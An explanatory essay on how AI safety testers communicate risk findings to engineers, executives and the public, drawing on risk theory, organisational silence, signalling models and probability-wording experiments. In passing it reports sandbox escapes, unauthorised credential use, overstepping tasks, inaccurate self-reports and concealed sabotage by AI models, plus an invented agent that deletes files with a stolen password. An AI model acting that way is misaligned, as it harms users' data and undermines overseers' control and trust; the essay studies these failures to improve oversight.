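# Communicating AI risk to engineers, executives and the public

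## What a risk judgement is and who has to act on it

AI risk communication means telling people what harm an AI system might do, clearly and early enough for them to act on it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build general-purpose AI models and employ safety staff to look for dangers in those models before and after release. These staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluation might check whether a model can break into a guarded computer network, and another whether it deletes files it has no permission to touch.

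Safety staff who test a model can rarely act on the results by themselves. Other people write the product's code, and senior managers make the release decision (whether to ship, delay, restrict or cancel a model or product). Most of the people who will live with the consequences work elsewhere. The testers therefore have to get others to act, and whether they succeed depends partly on what they say and partly on what the listener has the power to do.

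### The parts of a risk judgement

A tester passes on a risk judgement, which is a claim about what harm could happen, how likely and how bad it is, how sure the speaker is, and what to do about it.

The first few parts of a risk judgement date back at least to the risk engineering of the early 1980s. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined risk as a "set of triplets", {(S₁, L₁, X₁), (S₂, L₂, X₂), …}, where S is a scenario, L its likelihood and X the resulting damage. A complete answer therefore lists each way things can go wrong. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and leaves out the scenario. That may be enough for a statute, but an engineer who hears that a risk is "2% and serious" doesn't know what to fix until somebody describes the scenario.

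"Serious" also needs a scale. The severe harms in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) include any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An AI system that deletes one customer's folder falls far below that threshold but may still be reason enough to delay a launch. Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* distinguishes assessments that end in an adjective, such as a "small" risk, from those that end in probabilities and consequences. AI companies publish both kinds, sometimes about the same model.

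A risk judgement also includes the speaker's own doubt. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests of an upcoming model, Astra, showed large gains in hacking skill. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company "cannot rule out" the level it calls critical. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had not classified Astra as critical, but it still paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules. If the testers had reported only a best guess, they would have left out the doubt that OpenAI acted on.

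### From a test result to a judgement

A test result records what a model did under certain conditions, and the risk judgement that follows takes much more into account. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after testing it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that the company had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

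The 3.1% figure alone does not justify a rating of "low". Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. It looks excellent compared with the 39% of an earlier model, Mythos 5. The new model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was in a test, which Anthropic concedes makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also based its rating on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, tests by outsiders, and research into the model's inner workings.

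OpenAI writes that its evaluations measure proxies for danger, and that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It also commits to recording why it accepts a risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Published accounts can explain such judgements in much less detail. In its February 2026 report on its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted more misaligned behaviour in some areas, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage. It added that none of this had affected the assessment for deployment, which leaves readers to take the reasoning behind that conclusion on trust.

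Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these reports as they come out, complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the company's threshold decisions are still "a function of vibes". He agreed with the decision on biological weapons and, tentatively, with the "low" rating, but objected to a third decision, on how much the model speeds up AI research. Even on biology, he asked what higher score would have changed the answer. This is one critic's opinion, but testers can address the complaint by stating before the test which result would change their recommendation.

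### How a finding reaches a release decision

In a large developer, a handful of people pass the finding upward. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which test results trigger which safeguards or stops. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. The report presents the test evidence separately from the risk analysis, which includes a case for why the benefits justify the risks. Colleagues check the draft for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to the deployment plans.

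The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision and the internal criticism after the decision is made. They must explicitly approve it only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Risk Reports come out every three to six months and so aren't timed to launches, but a markedly more capable model needs its own analysis when it is released to the public.

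OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company can recommend anything from approval to further testing or stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, leadership may approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These details may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

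At both companies, then, specialists advise the executives, who decide. The finding also gets shorter as it moves up, from a thousand transcripts to a percentage, then a rating, then one line on a meeting agenda. A tester who thinks the short version is wrong can try escalation, which means passing the concern to someone with more authority to act on it.

### What each audience can do

Engineers can change the code, the tests and the training. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then strengthened the isolation around untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and monitored far more of its models' tool use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring requires an estimated 20% extra computing. OpenAI also expects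 its technical teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, though this gives them much less power than being able to move a launch.

Executives can postpone a launch and pay for the delay. In the same episode, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. A month later it dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in testing the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. In a statement that appears in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. Developers want a model that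 stays within its instructions but doesn't give up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at persisting with hard tasks, and an executive who is told only about the danger will hear about that improvement from someone else.

The public has the least control over any single release. People can stop using a product, buy a rival's, refuse to connect it to their email, vote, and press their governments for rules. All of this is slow, and much of it happens after a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI's decision but objected that a private company had made it. Public worry also does not lead directly to laws. CBS News reported that politicians from both major American parties had backed limits on AI development by then, while President Trump was dismissing calls for stronger guardrails.

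### One finding in three messages

In an invented example, a company is about to launch an AI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) that tidies up office files. Testers run it 1,000 times on realistic jobs. In 3 of those runs, it finds an administrator's password, uses it without permission and deletes files outside its assigned folder.

The observed rate is 0.3%. With so few events, the true rate could be much lower or higher, and a 95% interval is the usual way to express that uncertainty. Its lower end is the rate at which 3 or more events in 1,000 runs would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur that rarely. Here the interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%. The company expects 200,000 runs a day, so the best estimate is 200,000 × 0.003 = 600 unauthorised actions a day, with a range of roughly 120 to 1,750. If there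 had been no events in the 1,000 runs, the upper end would still be 0.37%, or about 740 unauthorised actions a day.

That range accounts only for random variation in the sample. If customers' jobs differ from the testers' jobs, the true number may lie outside it. The test also counted actions but did not measure how much damage each one does.

To the engineers, the testers might write:

> The clean-up agent fails the folder-limits test in 3 of 1,000 runs. In those runs, it reads the admin password in the settings file, logs in with it and deletes files outside the project folder. It should have stopped and asked the user. Replaying the saved logs for runs 212, 587 and 904 reproduces the failure.

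An engineer can start on that the same afternoon, but it leaves out what the failure means at 200,000 runs a day and how soon anyone needs the fix. The failure is also rare enough that an engineer could wrongly conclude it was fixed. An agent with no fix would pass a fresh 100-run test about 74% of the time and a 1,000-run test about 5% of the time.

The executives need something else:

> If we launch on 14 May, we expect about 600 unauthorised actions a day (plausibly 120 to 1,750), some of which will destroy customers' files. We can keep the date and ship with deletion switched off, but we promised that feature to two clients. Or we can wait three weeks for a fix and a larger retest, which would cost about $400,000. We recommend shipping without deletion. We need your decision by noon on Thursday, when the build freezes.

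This version leaves out the password and any discussion of whether the test jobs resemble real ones. Whoever drew up the options has also made part of the decision, because a fourth choice, such as a launch to a few hundred customers, won't be considered unless an executive thinks of it.

If the company launches with the flaw in place, the public version could read:

> In our tests, this assistant did something it had no permission to do in about 3 of every 1,000 tasks, including deleting files. If you give it ten tasks a day, that would happen about once a month. You may not get the files back, so we recommend keeping a backup and not connecting the assistant to anything you can't risk losing.

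The message says "about once a month" without giving the range, which runs from about once in five months to nearly three times a month. It also omits the total across all users and the fact that managers knew of the flaw and chose to launch. A customer may not need those last two facts to decide about backups, but a voter might care about them more than anything else in the text.

### Understanding, believing and acting

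Suppose the executive reads the message and launches on 14 May with nothing changed. The testers cannot tell from this what went wrong, or whether anything did. A clearer chart would help only if the executive misunderstood the number, perhaps by taking 600 for a yearly total. The executive may instead have understood the number but thought the test artificial, and not believed that customers would ever see such a thing. Or the executive may have understood and believed the warning but launched anyway, because the date could no longer be changed or because the feature seemed worth the risk.

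Researchers measure the three outcomes in different ways. They test understanding with a quiz on the content, and measure belief by asking people to rate how credible or likely the danger seems. To measure action, they have to watch what people do, because asking people what they would do is a weaker substitute. The outcomes don't have to occur in order. For example, a user may skip to the last line of the public message and make a backup without understanding the rate.

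Different kinds of evidence support different claims. An experiment that randomly assigns messages can show that one wording caused more belief or action than another, though the participants are often volunteers with little at stake. Interviews show how employees explain events inside a company, but not how common those events are. A case report establishes that something happened at least once under real pressure, but reporters seldom hear about warnings that people quietly heeded.

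## Theories of why warnings are not given, not believed or not acted on

Researchers have studied several points at which a warning can fail. Psychologists and management scholars have asked why people keep bad news to themselves, and economists have asked how far a listener should believe someone who wants a different decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA engineers came to accept a fault that later destroyed a space shuttle. None of this work began in AI companies, so it applies to them only by analogy, and the theories imply different remedies.

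### Why people keep bad news to themselves

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect. They held that people hesitate to pass on news simply because it is bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out more ordinary reasons to hesitate, such as fear of punishment or a quarrel with the listener. The theory therefore predicts that even a tester who did nothing wrong and has a kind boss will put off saying that the new model deletes files.

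Researchers disagree about why people withhold bad news. Messengers may be protecting their own image, since listeners can come to dislike them, or they may dread upsetting the listener. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 participants, found more support for the second motive. If that is right, an anonymous reporting form will help less than companies hope, because hiding the sender's name does little for someone who dreads spoiling a colleague's launch.

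People who speak up may still leave out the most important part. Ryan Bisel and colleagues named the moral mum effect in 2011, after finding that working adults who refused an unethical request tended not to call it unethical. Bisel and Kramer (2014), in *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests*, found that people cited company policy instead. Bisel and Kramer write that the 2011 team attributed the effect to politeness, because calling a request wrong also reflects badly on the person who made it.

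Suppose a manager wants to launch the file-tidying agent without fixing its fault, and an engineer answers that the release checklist forbids it. The manager can change the checklist, and the engineer's real objection, that customers will lose work without having agreed to the risk, never comes up. Managers can apparently make such objections easier to voice. Zanin, Bisel and Adame found in *Supervisor Moral Talk Contagion and Trust-in-Supervisor* that employees were about twice as likely to object in openly moral terms if their supervisor talked about ethics.

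Both theories start with one person facing another, but Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, asked why most of a company's employees may keep quiet about the same problem. In a shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, they trace the silence to senior managers who fear criticism, especially from subordinates. Many such managers also assume that employees are self-interested, or that disagreement is a sign that a company is unhealthy. These managers centralise decisions, seldom ask for opinions and react badly to the ones they get. Employees discuss their experiences with each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless.

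That conclusion can be exaggerated. If someone criticises a plan and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the criticism was the reason, whether or not it was. Managers who hear no objections at a release meeting may take the silence for agreement, because they can't tell whether people are satisfied or afraid.

Morrison and Milliken expect more silence in companies with many layers of management, a long-serving top team, or fierce competition for shrinking resources. Their remedies are less convincing, because they suggest bringing in new top managers but also list managers hired from outside as a possible cause of silence. Of the employed MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. So silence is common, but the figure doesn't show which of the proposed causes produced it.

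Teams in the same organisation can differ in how willing their members are to speak up, which suggests that silence does not come only from the top. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, reports such a difference between two teams in one hospital. A nurse on one team said of medication errors that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse on the other said, "You get put on trial!" Edmondson attributes the difference to psychological safety, "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". She distinguishes it from closeness, because members of a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree with one another.

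Edmondson then studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer asked for more help and feedback and talked more about their errors, and teams that did this more tended to perform better. Once she controlled for safety, a team's confidence in its own ability was not associated with these behaviours. The findings are correlations from one company, and part of the effect may run the other way, since people feel safer after a frank conversation has gone well. Her theory also concerns what people risk in front of teammates, and a tester who feels safe with them may still dread telling the chief executive that the launch has to be delayed.

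A count of reported concerns is hard to interpret. If one team reports twice as many problems as another, it may have a worse product, or its members may just be less afraid to report them.

### Why executives discount what they hear

Researchers who study failing software projects call it the deaf effect when a decision-maker receives bad news and carries on anyway. Morrison and Milliken offer one explanation, which is that people who feel threatened by criticism tend to ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack the critic's credibility. They also find criticism less accurate and less legitimate when it comes from a subordinate. Safety staff who report to the people they are warning would then start at a disadvantage, however good their evidence.

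Even an executive with no vanity would have some reason to discount a warning from people who want a different decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much information can get through in this situation. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and can send any message without penalty. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose the safety team is the sender and the executives are the receiver. Only the team knows the true risk, m, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The executives choose a response, y, such as how much to spend on safeguards. They want y to equal m, but the team wants it to equal m + 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between y and the value that side wants. Both sides know that their preferred responses differ by 0.1.

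Executives can't rely on exact risk figures in this setting. If they believed any number they heard, a team facing a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the response it wanted. The executives can foresee this and subtract 0.1, so the team adds 0.2, and soon the executives can learn nothing from the numbers.

A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the team says only "low" or "high" and switches from one to the other at a cut-off, c. After "low", the executives know that the risk lies between 0 and c, and their best response is the midpoint, c/2. After "high", it is (1 + c)/2. The team will keep to this rule only if, at a risk of exactly c, it doesn't mind which word it uses, a condition that Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, sets out for every such boundary. The response the team wants at that point, c + 0.1, must then lie halfway between the two responses on offer:

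c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4

c = 0.3

The executives therefore respond to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. When the risk is 0.3, the team wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. The team prefers to say "low" when the risk is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie.

A third message would not be credible. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the boundaries for any number of messages. Because the team wants the stronger response, his method makes each band of risk wider than the one below it by four times the disagreement, or 0.4 here. Three bands would have widths w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8. They must add up to 1, so w would be about −0.07, but a width cannot be negative. Three messages would fit if the disagreement were 0.05. At 0.25 or more, even two would not fit, and the executives would learn nothing from what the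 team said.

The vagueness does the most harm where the danger is greatest. Risks of 0.35 and 0.95 both produce a response of 0.65, which is far too strong for the first and far too weak for the second, although nobody has lied. The team also suffers, with an average loss of (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 from the vagueness plus 0.1² from the disagreement, or about 0.041. If the team could prove what it knows to the executives, its loss would fall to 0.01, even though they would still do a little less than it wants.

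Sobel points out that communication can also break down completely between people who agree. If the executives ignore every message, the team has no reason to put any information into its messages, so the executives are right to ignore them. A company could get stuck in this pattern after a few bad experiences. Words also have no meaning of their own in the model. Dean remarks that the names of football teams would work as well as any other signal, because the receiver learns what a message means only from when the sender uses it.

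Real safety staff differ from this sender in ways that should let them convey more. Some feel bound to tell the truth, and staff will need the executives' trust again. Most also have more than one thing to report, which helps. Sobel describes later work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender who can't credibly say how bad either of two problems is can still credibly say which is worse. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies and fixes errors in the original proof, but the basic result has held up.

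### Why evidence and costly acts convey more than words

A safety team can call a risk "high" whatever its actual level, but it can't produce real logs of a break-in that never happened. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of checkable information, such as these logs, to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. In their approach, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

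Suppose the executives can verify the team's logs, and the true risk is 0.9. The executives would respond at 0.65 to the word "high" and at 0.9 to the logs. The team wants a response of 1.0, so it shows the logs. Once teams with the gravest findings do this, only teams with milder findings say "high" without showing logs, and the executives respond to the word less. The team with the next-gravest finding then has a reason to show its logs too, and so on down the scale. In the end, the executives barely respond to an unsupported warning. A tester who has a well-founded worry but has not yet had the chance to run a test is therefore largely ignored.

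The logic is reversed for people who want a weaker response, such as a product manager eager to launch. They would show reassuring results if they had any, so an executive should treat it as a bad sign if they show none. All of this assumes that executives know the evidence exists and can judge it. Sobel adds another limit with the example of a pianist, who can prove how well she plays but not that she can play no better, since she may be holding back. The same is true of tests of AI models. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers did not find the right way to bring it out.

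When no proof is available, a warning can gain credibility if giving it requires a sacrifice. In the standard example, which Sobel takes from the economist Michael Spence, able workers stay in education to show employers their ability, and this works because studying is easier for them than for others. A sacrifice that is equally hard for everybody can also help if only people with a serious concern are willing to make it. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on work by Austen-Smith and Banks, who let the sender in the 1982 model talk and also throw away money.

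In the example above, suppose the team can say "low" or "medium" freely, but to say "severe" it must give up something worth 0.1125 on its loss scale, such as weeks of its own time on a retest. Three messages then become credible, with boundaries at risks of 0.1 and 0.6 and responses of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.8. At a risk of 0.6, the team wants a response of 0.7. "Medium" misses that by 0.35, a loss of 0.1225. "Severe" misses it by 0.1, a loss of 0.01, and the sacrifice brings the total to the same 0.1225. The team will therefore say "severe" only when the risk is above 0.6.

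The executives' average loss falls by about half, from 0.031 to 0.016, but the team's rises from 0.041 to 0.071 once the fee is included. A company that waits for someone to threaten to resign before it takes a warning seriously does learn something from the threat, but it could have learned it with less harm to the employee by reading the logs.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Executives can lose faith in a team even when its goals match their own exactly. Suppose reviewers look into 1,000 concerns, of which 5% are serious, and flag 80% of the serious ones and 20% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, but they assume the reviewers are reasonably accurate. The reviewers would still issue 230 warnings, of which 190 would be false alarms.

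| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged concerns (about 17%) are serious, so an executive who complains that five in six warnings are false alarms is right. But a flagged concern is still about thirteen times as likely to be serious as an unflagged one, and an executive who stops reading the flags will miss 40 of the 50 serious cases.

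Because harmless cases are so much more common, false flags lower the share of warnings that are serious, currently 17%, more than missed dangers do. Catching every serious case would raise the share only to 21%, while halving the false flags would raise it to 30%. Reviewers who care about their reputation therefore have a motive to keep doubtful concerns to themselves. Checking the flagged cases a second time is safer than withholding them. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on 32 serious cases and 38 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining warnings would be serious. However, it would also miss 8 serious cases that the first check caught, and two teams that use the same flawed test won't make independent mistakes.

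The 17% figure doesn't account for the cost of each kind of error. Acting on every flag means acting 230 times to stop 40 serious problems, which is worthwhile if a serious problem costs more than 5.75 times as much as the action. Suppose an investigation costs $20,000 and a serious problem costs $2 million. Investigating every flag would cost $4.6 million and prevent $80 million of damage, provided that investigating a serious problem always leads to a fix. Cancelling a $2 million product on every flag would cost $460 million to prevent the same damage. An executive can therefore reasonably refuse to cancel a product over a warning but agree to three days of checks over the same warning.

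### How a known fault becomes normal

Ignoring a warning usually has no visible consequence, and people learn from that. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Rubber-like O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had objected to launching in the forecast cold. Their managers backed them at first but then reversed the company's position, and NASA went ahead.

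The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Thiokol had first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. As the damage got worse, NASA played it down in briefings to management.

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she took up the case as an example of misconduct because the Commission had reported broken rules. She closely studied the three most controversial apparent violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules each time. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985, using a collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 government interviews and her own interviews. She concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct".

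Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book, describes how it worked. Whenever the O-rings suffered more damage than the design allowed for but the shuttle returned safely, engineers reinterpreted the damage as something they understood and could tolerate. The formal review before each flight then confirmed their interpretation. Tight budgets and schedules also made trade-offs between cost and safety routine. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) adds that knowledge was scattered among separate parts of the organisation, so few people could see the whole pattern.

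A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If every flight had a 5% chance of disaster, 20 flights in a row would still succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Like someone who sends a warning without logs to support it, they had little to show, and they were asking people to see danger in a kind of damage that both organisations had accepted for years.

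The same thing could happen to the file-tidying agent without anyone breaking a rule. It launches with 3 unauthorised actions in 1,000 runs, and few customers complain. The next version has 5 in 1,000, which reviewers compare with 3 rather than with the original requirement of none. By the fourth version, a tester who objects to 9 in 1,000 seems to be making a fuss about a known issue.

Normalisation of deviance is more useful for explaining an accident than for predicting one. Engineers tolerate many oddities that turn out to be harmless, and the theory doesn't help them identify the dangerous ones in advance. If they agreed before a test on what result would make them stop, they could at least notice when they were about to relax that limit.

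### Getting senior managers to pay attention

According to the theory of issue selling, which Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out in 1993, senior managers can deal with only a few of the matters competing for their time, so the people below them have to sell an issue before anyone will act on it. A safety concern has to compete with matters such as a late supplier or a rival's new product, as well as overcome any resistance to bad news. Whether managers act on a finding may therefore depend on when they hear it.

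Managers judge their audience before they raise an issue. Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, asked middle managers what makes a moment good or bad for raising an issue. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (2001), in *Moves that matter*, collected 82 accounts of managers' attempts to sell an issue. The accounts pointed to how managers package the issue, whom they involve and when they raise it. These accounts record what managers believe works, and a manager who blames a failure on bad timing may have had a weak case.

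This advice on packaging conflicts with research on the moral mum effect. Dutton's managers might see presenting a moral worry as a business cost as a skill, while Bisel and his colleagues treat the missing moral language as a problem. Both may be right about the same conversation. If a tester says the fault will cost $2 million in refunds, the executive will probably listen, and may then decide the company can afford the refunds.

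### Where the theories disagree

Issue selling explains failed warnings largely by how the message is presented, which plays no part in the 1982 model's explanation. If executives distrust a team's aims, better wording won't help, but closer aims or checkable evidence would. A researcher could in principle compare the two explanations by giving executives the same warning from senders with different interests, then two wordings of it from one sender. For a company with little time, providing checkable evidence looks more useful than rewording the warning, because evidence should help under either theory and rewording only under issue selling.

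Theories of silence place the fault earlier, in the harm that speaking up can do to the messenger. Edmondson, and Morrison and Milliken, would reduce that harm, but costly signalling works only because the messenger has something to lose. Suppose a friendlier climate leads the reviewers in the false-alarm example to flag 48 of the 50 serious cases instead of 40, and also to flag 40% of the harmless ones. Executives would then hear about nearly every serious case, but only 11% of the flags would be serious, down from 17%. Most companies would probably still gain, provided that they paid for the extra checking, but without it the executives may stop reading the flags.

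Theories also disagree about why listeners ignore warnings. If executives ignore them because they fear criticism, a company can appoint braver executives. But new appointees will make little difference if they face the same launch date and the same bonus, or if they inherit review papers that already describe the fault as acceptable. The Challenger disaster doesn't settle this, because people at different levels failed in different ways. The Presidential Commission found that those who made the launch decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers gave way. It thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if they had known all the facts. The managers who heard the engineers' objections the evening before the launch can't claim the same ignorance, and according to Vaughan they were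 following the rules.

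## Experiments on words, numbers and charts for stating risk

A tester who decides to report a risk still has to choose between words ("unlikely"), a number ("0.3%") and a coloured square on a chart. In most experiments on this choice, participants read about floods, hostages, unemployment and the climate rather than AI, so the results apply to AI test reports only by analogy.

### Words such as "likely"

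In March 1951, American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the warning, thought the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

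Kent proposed a short list of terms with a number for each, from "almost certain" (about 93%) through "probable" (about 75%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). He wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody can estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". In a companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found that people generally agreed on what "probable" and its equivalents meant but disagreed a good deal about other terms.

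Official bodies now publish lists that define probability words with numbers, but few readers look at them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability above 66% and "unlikely" for one below 33%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in one of these studies put "likely" at 54% on average and "unlikely" at 44%. Those averages are only 10 points apart, while the panel's definitions are at least 33 points apart. In another of the studies, participants clicked through to the definitions only one time in eight.

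Wintle and colleagues tested three ways of presenting definitions of probability words. They recruited 924 volunteers, about half of them in Australia, and showed them eight sentences from American intelligence reports. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a table of definitions, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

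The researchers then measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a reader takes it to mean 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) out of a total span of 19 (1 to 20), an overlap of 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
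| Pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who could open the table or the pop-up did so. Readers' best estimates also varied more for negative words, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", against 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for safety staff, who mostly warn about things that probably won't happen. No group saw numbers alone, so the experiment supports adding a number to the word but not replacing the word with a number.

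Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lists that define uncertainty terms by what people already take them to mean, and readers understood these lists better than the official ones.

Very small risks are harder to put into words. Harris (2022) reports that laypeople could not find phrases to distinguish ten probabilities that matter in ear, nose and throat surgery, and advises surgeons to use numbers for such risks. Describing the file-tidying agent's failure rate of 0.3% raises the same problem, because "very unlikely" fits that rate but also fits one a tenth as high.

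### How numbers change a decision

Understanding a warning better may not change a reader's decision, so Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, measured support for action among 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers. In one scenario, the Islamic State group holds three aid workers hostage in Syria. Some officials, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to rescue them alive. The others read 65% and 80% instead. The officials rated their support for a raid and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

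In a sample of 199 officials, the numbers lowered average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials read several versions of the hostage scenario and of two others, a drone strike and military aid. Across all of these, the numbers lowered support for action by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. In the same hostage scenario that the first group read, however, support fell by 0.92. A larger online sample of 1,458 people showed an overall drop of 0.45. Among the officials, the evidence for lower support comes mostly from the hostage scenario.

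Friedman and colleagues don't establish why numbers made people more cautious. Readers who see 65% and 80% can multiply them to get only a 52% chance that the raid succeeds, which they can't do with "likely" and "very likely". The two versions may also have conveyed different odds. Friedman and colleagues translated "likely" as 65% and "unlikely" as 35%, but volunteers in the study by Wintle and colleagues took those words to mean about 75% and 22% when they read them out of context. If the officials understood the words the same way, the version with numbers described a riskier raid than the version with words.

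Which step the executive regards as risky also matters. In the experiment it was the raid, and the closest equivalent at an AI company is a launch. But if the testers are asking for an expensive redesign, the executive might see that as the risky step, and numbers might then make them more cautious about paying for it.

Words can imply advice that numbers leave out. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", even though another group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, likewise found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the opposite. A tester who reports a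 risk as "0.3%" should therefore also say what to do about it.

Collins and Mandel also tested how using words or numbers affects a forecaster's reputation. When an event the forecaster had called improbable happened anyway, the forecaster's reputation suffered less if they had used numbers. When the event did not happen, forecasters who had used words had the better reputation.

People can also react differently to equivalent numbers. Pighin et al. (2023) describe a study in which more people said they would cancel a trip over a "1 in 13" chance of infection than over a "10 in 130" chance. A company that publishes several failure rates can at least state them all per 1,000 tasks.

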